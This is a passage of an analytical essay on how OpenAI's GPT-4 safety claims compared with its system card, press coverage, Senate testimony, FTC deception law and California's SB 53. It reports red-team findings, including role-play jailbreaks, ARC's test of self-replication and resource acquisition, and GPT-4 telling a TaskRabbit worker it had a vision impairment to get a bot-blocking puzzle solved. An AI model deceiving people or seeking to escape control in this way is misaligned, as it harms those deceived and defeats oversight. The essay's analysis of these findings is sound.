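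Press reports also changed the warnings. Guzman reported that it was harder for GPT-4 "to evade guardrails", but OpenAI meant that it was harder for users to do so. Kahn wrote that GPT-4 could, for example, help someone make chemical weapons or explosives from household products. This resembles a case in the system card in which GPT-4-early gave instructions and the release version refused. Kahn didn't distinguish between the versions, so his readers may have got a worse impression of the released model than the card supports.

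Kahn had also interviewed OpenAI's researchers on launch day. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, asked, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He said OpenAI had judged the safeguards effective enough for release. His reasons included the company's terms of use, its monitoring, and the fact that GPT-4 hallucinated less and was harder to jailbreak than earlier models.

Sutskever gave this fairly frank defence to a business magazine rather than to specialists, so OpenAI evidently didn't avoid discussing jailbreaks with the press. His question, "how flawed?", was the right one, but the only answer in Kahn's article is a comparison with earlier models.

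### The figures in April

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) described the company's work in plain language, with sections on children, privacy and accuracy. These subjects suggest that it was written for the general public, and perhaps for governments, since OpenAI also called for regulation.

The company repeated the 82% and 40% figures but left out the product page's qualifier, "on our internal evaluations".

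OpenAI also repeated the 82% figure under the heading "Protecting children". The figure covers disallowed content in general, and OpenAI has published no separate result for content that could harm children. A parent reading this section could easily have taken the figure as a measure of how much safer GPT-4 was for a child.

The caveats in the April post were general. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't predict all the ways people would abuse its technology, that ChatGPT might not always be accurate, and that there was "much more work to do" on hallucinations. The post didn't mention jailbreaks, although OpenAI had printed two working examples in the March system card. Warning that some people will try to misuse a model is weaker than admitting that they can succeed with a cleverly worded request.

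Trade publications repeated the 82% figure. SiliconANGLE (2023) included it in a passage about blocks on hateful, violent and adult content, which it described as continuously improving. Tech Monitor added some of the missing context, reporting that security researchers had tricked ChatGPT into producing hate speech and malicious code by asking it to impersonate a bad AI.

Tech Monitor then wrote that, according to OpenAI, this was less likely to happen with GPT-4, and cited the 82% figure. The figure can't support that claim, because OpenAI never disclosed whether the test behind it included such tricks. When Wei and colleagues later tested a popular role-play prompt, GPT-4 answered harmful requests only about 23% less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

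OpenAI also wrote that it had waited more than six months to release GPT-4, that future systems might need longer, and that governments would have to make sure "no one cuts corners to get ahead". It didn't mention its forecasters' prediction that waiting longer to release GPT-4 would have reduced racing.

### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He made different claims in his written and spoken testimony.

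The written version of Altman's (2023) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* repeated the 82% and 40% figures. The 82% figure appeared again in a section on children's safety. OpenAI's copy gives the submission date as 22 June, five weeks after the hearing, so the senators may not have had this exact text that day.

The written testimony also contains a figure that was missing from all the launch texts. Altman wrote that GPT-4 refused "more than 99% of the time" when someone asked it for disallowed content. This is an absolute rate, the kind of figure that readers needed in order to make sense of the 82%. If both figures come from the same test, the old rate follows from the new one:

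old rate = new rate ÷ (1 − 0.82), which is less than 1% ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6%

GPT-3.5 would then have refused more than 94% of the requests, and the advertised 82% would be an improvement of less than five percentage points. Across millions of requests, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 0.9% would still prevent many of them. But saying that refusals rose "from about 95% to about 99%" gives a very different impression from "82% less likely". The two figures may also come from different sets of prompts, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

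Directly after the 99% figure, Altman wrote that OpenAI's models "can generate disallowed or inaccurate information in some cases". In the section on children's safety, he followed the 82% figure by acknowledging that the systems "are not perfect". As on Twitter, he placed the caveats close to the claims but kept them general. When he described OpenAI's safety practices, he said GPT-4 was trained to refuse harmful requests but didn't mention that jailbreaks could defeat this training. A senator could reasonably have concluded that the remaining 1% were random errors, when OpenAI knew that users could cause such failures on purpose.

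According to the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), Altman told the senators in his spoken opening statement that GPT-4 was more likely to respond helpfully and truthfully, and to refuse harmful requests, "than any other widely deployed model of similar capability". He used no percentages in that statement.

Altman was now comparing GPT-4's safety with that of all other models, a bolder claim than any in the launch messages, where OpenAI compared it only with its own earlier models. He gave no evidence in the statement, and OpenAI had published no test of refusals that included another company's model.

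The words "of similar capability" greatly narrow the claim. In OpenAI's March results, GPT-4 beat the best language model from outside the company by almost 16 percentage points on the MMLU test. If that gap still existed in May, GPT-4 may have had few or no rivals of similar capability. The claim could then be true, but the senators could learn little from it about how safe GPT-4 was.

It still reached a large audience. Good Morning America (2023), the website of an American breakfast television programme, quoted it in full, followed by Altman's statement that government regulation would be critical. His call for regulation acknowledged serious risks, but he was asking for help with "increasingly powerful models", which directs attention to future systems rather than to the weaknesses of the one already on sale.

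Shortly before Altman spoke, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that companies should be required to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers examine them. OpenAI had disclosed GPT-4's known risks in its system card two months earlier. Altman didn't mention the card in his opening statement, although it would have been a good answer to the senator.

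### The outside experts

Altman also told the senators that before releasing any new system, OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". The written testimony describes a more modest role for outside experts, who give feedback and help identify potential concerns. In the technical report, OpenAI had written only that it was "committed to independent auditing" and had shared some first steps.

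A test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, was probably the closest thing to an independent audit of GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC let the model run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at the overall task.

In one part of the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC later explained that one of its researchers had supervised the exchange and copied the model's messages into the chat.

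ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released, and couldn't fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements in areas that had limited the earlier ones. According to the card, ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could make a reliable judgement. Altman's written testimony accurately called the work "a preliminary model evaluation", whereas "independent audits" suggests something much more complete.

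Other experts looked for particular dangers. One connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers' catalogues, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester tried to order one of the chemicals to a home address. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home anyway. OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or the supplier knew the tester worked at a university. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

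Testing can reveal a risk without settling whether a company should release the model. In the acknowledgements, OpenAI listed 41 testers by name and wrote that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAIs policies". Their participation therefore shouldn't be counted as approval, though the disclaimer doesn't show that any of them opposed the launch. On the product page, OpenAI told customers that it had worked with more than 50 experts, and a reader could easily have taken that number as a kind of approval.

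OpenAI continued to publicise the number of outside testers, reporting in a later safety update that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. It said it had used their findings on early versions of the model to build tests for later ones. This partly addresses a weakness of the GPT-4 exercise, in which the experts had tested versions that differed from the one released to the public.

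## Do the two accounts contradict each other?

"Most aligned" compares GPT-4 with OpenAI's earlier models, while "brittle" describes how its safeguards handle inputs they weren't built for, so both can be true. Whether the headline claims would mislead someone who read nothing else is a separate question, because true statements can still leave people with a false belief.

If alignment came as a single score, the first question would be easy. The two statements would both hold whenever

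GPT-3.5's score < GPT-4's score < the score of a reliably safe model

Nobody has a single score for alignment. A model can get better at refusing requests and worse at resisting attacks, so whether the two accounts contradict each other depends on what "aligned" means.

### Three readings of "most aligned"

The narrowest reading is that GPT-4 refuses forbidden requests more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI's own tests support this claim, and OpenAI also makes it in the system card. The claim may not hold for every kind of content, since GPT-4 wrote false stories for NewsGuard that GPT-3.5 had declined to write.

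On the product page, OpenAI also called GPT-4 "safer", which depends on how much damage an answer can do as well as how often the model gives one. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 18% as often as GPT-3.5. To cancel out that improvement, its answers would have to be more harmful by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6

OpenAI published no measure of this. In the card, OpenAI judged GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, so the factor was probably well below 5.6 in that field. It also found that GPT-4 without mitigations could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. The claim that GPT-4 is "safer" is therefore plausible for direct requests, but OpenAI didn't prove it.

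"Aligned" can also mean that a model does what its users want. OpenAI used the word roughly this way in the research post, which described fine-tuning the model to align it with "the user's intent within guardrails". The preference test supports the "most aligned" claim in this sense, because labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of both versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that result in the system card, so the two accounts don't contradict each other on this reading either.

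Altman leaned towards this second meaning in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman later in March 2023. He again called GPT-4 the company's most capable and most aligned model, but he said that RLHF might not be mainly an alignment technique, because it also makes a model more useful. In his view, better methods for alignment tend to improve capability, and vice versa. If he's right, the two claims in "most capable and aligned" partly overlap.

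He also told Fridman that he wanted alignment to improve faster than capability. None of the launch figures can show whether it did. He said OpenAI hadn't yet discovered how to align a very powerful system, which rules out the broadest meaning of "aligned", that alignment is a solved problem.

Doing what users want has drawbacks. OpenAI warned in a footnote to the card about "sycophancy", a model's tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, which can get worse as models grow. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was easier to mislead in some of their tests because it followed instructions more precisely. If alignment means doing what users want, that precision could make GPT-4 both more aligned and more vulnerable to certain attacks.

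The remaining reading is that GPT-4 follows its rules under attack. As an absolute claim, this is false, and OpenAI contradicted it in the system card by printing two jailbreaks that worked. OpenAI did partly claim in the card that GPT-4 resists attacks better than earlier models, writing that it had reduced the range of exploits "that the model succumbs to". Outside tests don't settle that comparison, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 against some attacks and worse against others.

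The two accounts contradict each other only if "most aligned" means that GPT-4 reliably followed its rules when people tried to make it break them. Neither Altman nor OpenAI wrote on launch day that it did.

### Would the headline claims mislead a reader?

The case against OpenAI starts with the superlative "most aligned model". There is no agreed measure of alignment, so an ordinary reader can't check the claim and may well take "aligned" to mean "safe". The product page's headline promised "safer and more useful responses" without qualification.

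The words "still flawed, still limited" are a good defense of Altman's post. Anyone who read the whole post knew that he wasn't presenting a finished product, even if they couldn't tell what the flaws were. But a customer who went straight to the product page would not have seen his caveat.

The 82% figure is a more serious problem because it sounds precise but doesn't show how often GPT-4 failed. OpenAI can reply that it charted the failure rates in the system card, but the chart doesn't print their values.

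A better reply is that OpenAI had little reason to hide the rate. Altman later told the Senate in writing that GPT-4 refused such requests more than 99% of the time. If that number comes from the same test, it would have looked at least as impressive on the product page as the 82%. This makes it less likely that OpenAI hid the rate on purpose, but it doesn't help a customer who never saw the rate.

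OpenAI also advertised the 82% figure without saying which version of GPT-4 it applied to. In the research post, OpenAI told developers that requests to "gpt-4" would automatically go to newer versions over time, and that it would support the March version until 14 June. The company could therefore replace the tested model within three months and leave the figure on the page.

Critics can also point out that the fullest caveats were in the longest document. But it's hard to accuse OpenAI of concealment, because it published the system card, which included jailbreaks that anyone could copy, on the same day as the advertising. OpenAI also admitted in the research post that jailbreaks worked, and the product page linked to its research on GPT-4.

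However, publishing a warning doesn't ensure that the people who need it will see it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a chatbot has no particular reason to open a research article, let alone a 60-page PDF. The defence is strong for researchers and journalists, whose job includes reading such documents, but weak for customers.

OpenAI's policy of learning from deployment is also part of its defence. The company said openly that it expected to find problems in use and fix them, and even on the product page it promised to update GPT-4 "at a regular cadence as more people use it". A company with that policy will naturally release a model with imperfect safeguards.

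But the policy is a reason to release a flawed model, not to describe it in flattering terms. If anything, it makes plain warnings more important, because customers and their users will run into the failures the company hopes to learn from.

In the system card, OpenAI also warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it right about familiar things begin to trust it about unfamiliar ones. Advertising GPT-4 as "40% more likely to produce factual responses" could create similar trust before customers have tried the model, which is another reason to be careful with such claims.

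The launch messages were unlikely to mislead someone who followed the links, but the product page on its own could easily have misled a customer about attacks, mostly because of what OpenAI left out.

### The "net impression" test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deceptive advertising in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group in Washington, summarised the statement in *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), its complaint about GPT-4. Under this test, a company deceives consumers if something it claims, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person about a "material" point.

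"Material" means likely to affect what the consumer does, such as whether to buy the product. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It judges the overall, or "net", impression an advertisement leaves rather than each sentence separately, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

Under the Commission's 1983 statement, accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print may not be enough either. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, the Commission told companies to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, and not to put it behind a link if it is an integral part of the claim.

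These rules apply only if the headline gives a false impression in the first place. A true headline doesn't need a cure.

Altman's post would probably pass. The Commission generally doesn't pursue puffery, the legal term for vague praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. "Most aligned" may be too technical to fully qualify as puffery, but it is vague, and Altman included a caveat in the same message.

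The 82% figure is too specific to be puffery. A company needs a reasonable basis for a claim like this before advertising it, and OpenAI had run tests. No public evidence shows that the figure was wrong. If customers understood the claim as a comparison with GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own prompts, it wasn't deceptive.

The risk for OpenAI is that customers might infer that the refusals would also hold against people trying to get around them. The Commission can treat an implied claim as deceptive if reasonable consumers would draw it from the advertisement. A business planning a public chatbot would care whether the claim about refusals was true.

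OpenAI's caveat on the product page was the phrase "adversarial prompts" in a separate section, which wouldn't do much to correct that impression. The research post was clearer, but customers had to follow a link to reach it.

It is unknown whether many customers drew the inference. When an implied claim isn't obvious, the Commission often relies on surveys of what consumers took from an advertisement, and nobody seems to have done one for GPT-4. When a claim targets a particular group, the Commission also considers how reasonable members of that group would understand it. A programmer may have known in March 2023 that people jailbreak chatbots, while a shop owner looking for a customer-service tool may not have. The case against the product page is therefore arguable but not clear.

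Three weeks later, in its April post on safety, OpenAI repeated the 82% under the heading "Protecting children". Each sentence may be accurate, but the heading suggests a measurement of children's safety that OpenAI never published. This comes much closer than Altman's "most aligned" to the kind of net impression that the Commission objects to.

### How the complaint used the system card

CAIDP filed its complaint with the Commission on 30 March 2023, 16 days after the launch. It asked the agency to investigate OpenAI, halt further commercial deployment of GPT models, and require independent assessments before future releases. It also asked for a public system for reporting incidents with GPT-4.

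In the deception section of its complaint, CAIDP argued that GPT-4's own false statements, usually called hallucinations, "should best be understood as “deception.”" The complaint did not compare OpenAI's launch claims with the company's admissions, and it quoted neither "most aligned" nor the 82% figure.

That is an unusual use of the word. The Commission's test concerns what a company represents to consumers, and a chatbot's mistake about history isn't obviously a representation by OpenAI about its product. CAIDP came closer to a usual case when it cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though their criticism was about GPT-4's ability rather than its safety. They had criticised OpenAI's exam results because the model might have seen test questions during training.

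CAIDP used the system card mainly to show that OpenAI knew about GPT-4's risks. It quoted the company's findings on bias, cyberattacks, disinformation and overreliance, and repeatedly concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks". It also cited the forecasters' prediction that a later and quieter launch would reduce racing between companies. On this argument, OpenAI's detailed account of the dangers made its decision to sell the model harder to excuse.

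The complaint also quotes the "brittle" sentence, but after "limited and remain brittle" CAIDP replaced the words "in some cases" with an ellipsis, which made the admission sound more general than it was. CAIDP's claim that "No independent assessment was undertaken prior to deployment" was also weak, since the Alignment Research Center had tested early versions of GPT-4. However, that test was preliminary and fell far short of the full assessment CAIDP wanted.

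A company might reasonably object that treating candour about a model's risks as evidence against its developer gives developers a reason to be less candid. But never counting such disclosures against the developer would be worse, because a company could then sell almost anything as long as it described the dangers in enough detail.

The Commission had addressed part of this problem ten days earlier, in guidance on AI and deception that CAIDP quoted in both its complaint and its press release. The Commission told companies that "merely warning your customers about misuse" was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors", and that deterrents should be "durable, built-in features" rather than optional ones that other people could remove. GPT-4's refusals were built in, but it is hard to call them "durable" if they were also "brittle". The guidance supports the view that disclosing a weakness doesn't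 excuse it, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's advertising was false.

### What the Commission asked in July 2023

Christabel Randolph, a CAIDP fellow, told the commissioners at a public meeting on 18 May that the group had not received even an acknowledgement, according to CAIDP's page on the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023).

On 13 July The Washington Post revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI, and published a leaked copy of its demand for information. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* describes such a demand as a kind of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit, in an investigation that is supposed to be private. Receiving one doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

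The FTC's 20-page demand covered how OpenAI had "built, tested and advertised" its models, in the words of LexBlog's *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc* (2023). Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) lists the company's "disclosures and representations" among the subjects. The Commission also asked how OpenAI assessed the safety of its products before launch and how it retrained its models, according to Mintz (2023). These questions would easily have covered a comparison of OpenAI's advertising with its system card.

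The Commission was at least as interested in possible harm to consumers, "including reputational harm", and in personal data. It asked what OpenAI did about false or disparaging statements that its models made about real people. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* gives more detail on these questions. The Commission also asked about a leak of users' information in March 2023. These law firms' summaries don't mention "most aligned" or the 82%.

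Altman replied on Twitter that it was "very disappointing" to see the request start with a leak. He added that OpenAI would work with the Commission and that "we are confident we follow the law", as Search Engine Journal reported.

CAIDP presented the inquiry as a result of its complaint and wrote that the demand "closely traces" the issues it had raised. The subjects overlap a great deal, but any consumer-protection agency would be likely to ask about them, and the Commission didn't credit CAIDP in any statement that the group quotes.

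On 15 November 2023, CAIDP sent the Commission a further 37 pages of evidence and urged it to move the investigation forward and issue an order. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a finding about GPT-4's launch claims since then. It can close an inquiry, or leave it open, without ruling on the claims, so the lack of a finding doesn't clear OpenAI.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California has since enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (September 2025). It forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances.

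AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from one of two other causes described in an analysis by the California State Assembly. These are a model evading its developer's or user's control, and a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form.

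Even if SB 53 had been in force in March 2023, it would almost certainly not have covered the claims OpenAI made about GPT-4 that month. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. OpenAI never disclosed how many operations it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

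The subject of the claims is a bigger obstacle, because it would remain even if OpenAI made the same claims about a larger model today. "Most aligned" doesn't refer to catastrophic risk, and the 82% figure covers disallowed content in general, including hate speech and advice on self-harm. A prosecutor would have to argue, implausibly, that customers understood one of these claims as a statement about mass casualties or enormous damage.

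A small change in wording could make the law apply to such a claim. Suppose a developer advertised that its new model was "82% less likely to help make biological weapons" and didn't mention a jailbreak it knew defeated the safeguard. The advertisement would be a statement about managing catastrophic risk, and omitting the jailbreak could make it materially misleading. The developer might still rely on the good-faith exception, but it would have to explain why the omission was reasonable.

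SB 53 does little about where caveats appear. According to the text on CounselStack, it requires developers to publish certain information about their frontier models but lets them include it in a larger document, such as a system card. A company can satisfy these disclosure rules with a document that few customers will open. The Commission's net impression test remains the better tool for judging a headline whose qualifications appear elsewhere.

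The ban could also make companies say less about catastrophic risk. A commenter on LessWrong's *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a company's safest course may be to avoid the subject in interviews and posts. This is a reasonable worry about voluntary remarks like Altman's, which lawyers can advise against. Companies would find it harder to stay silent in formal documents, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
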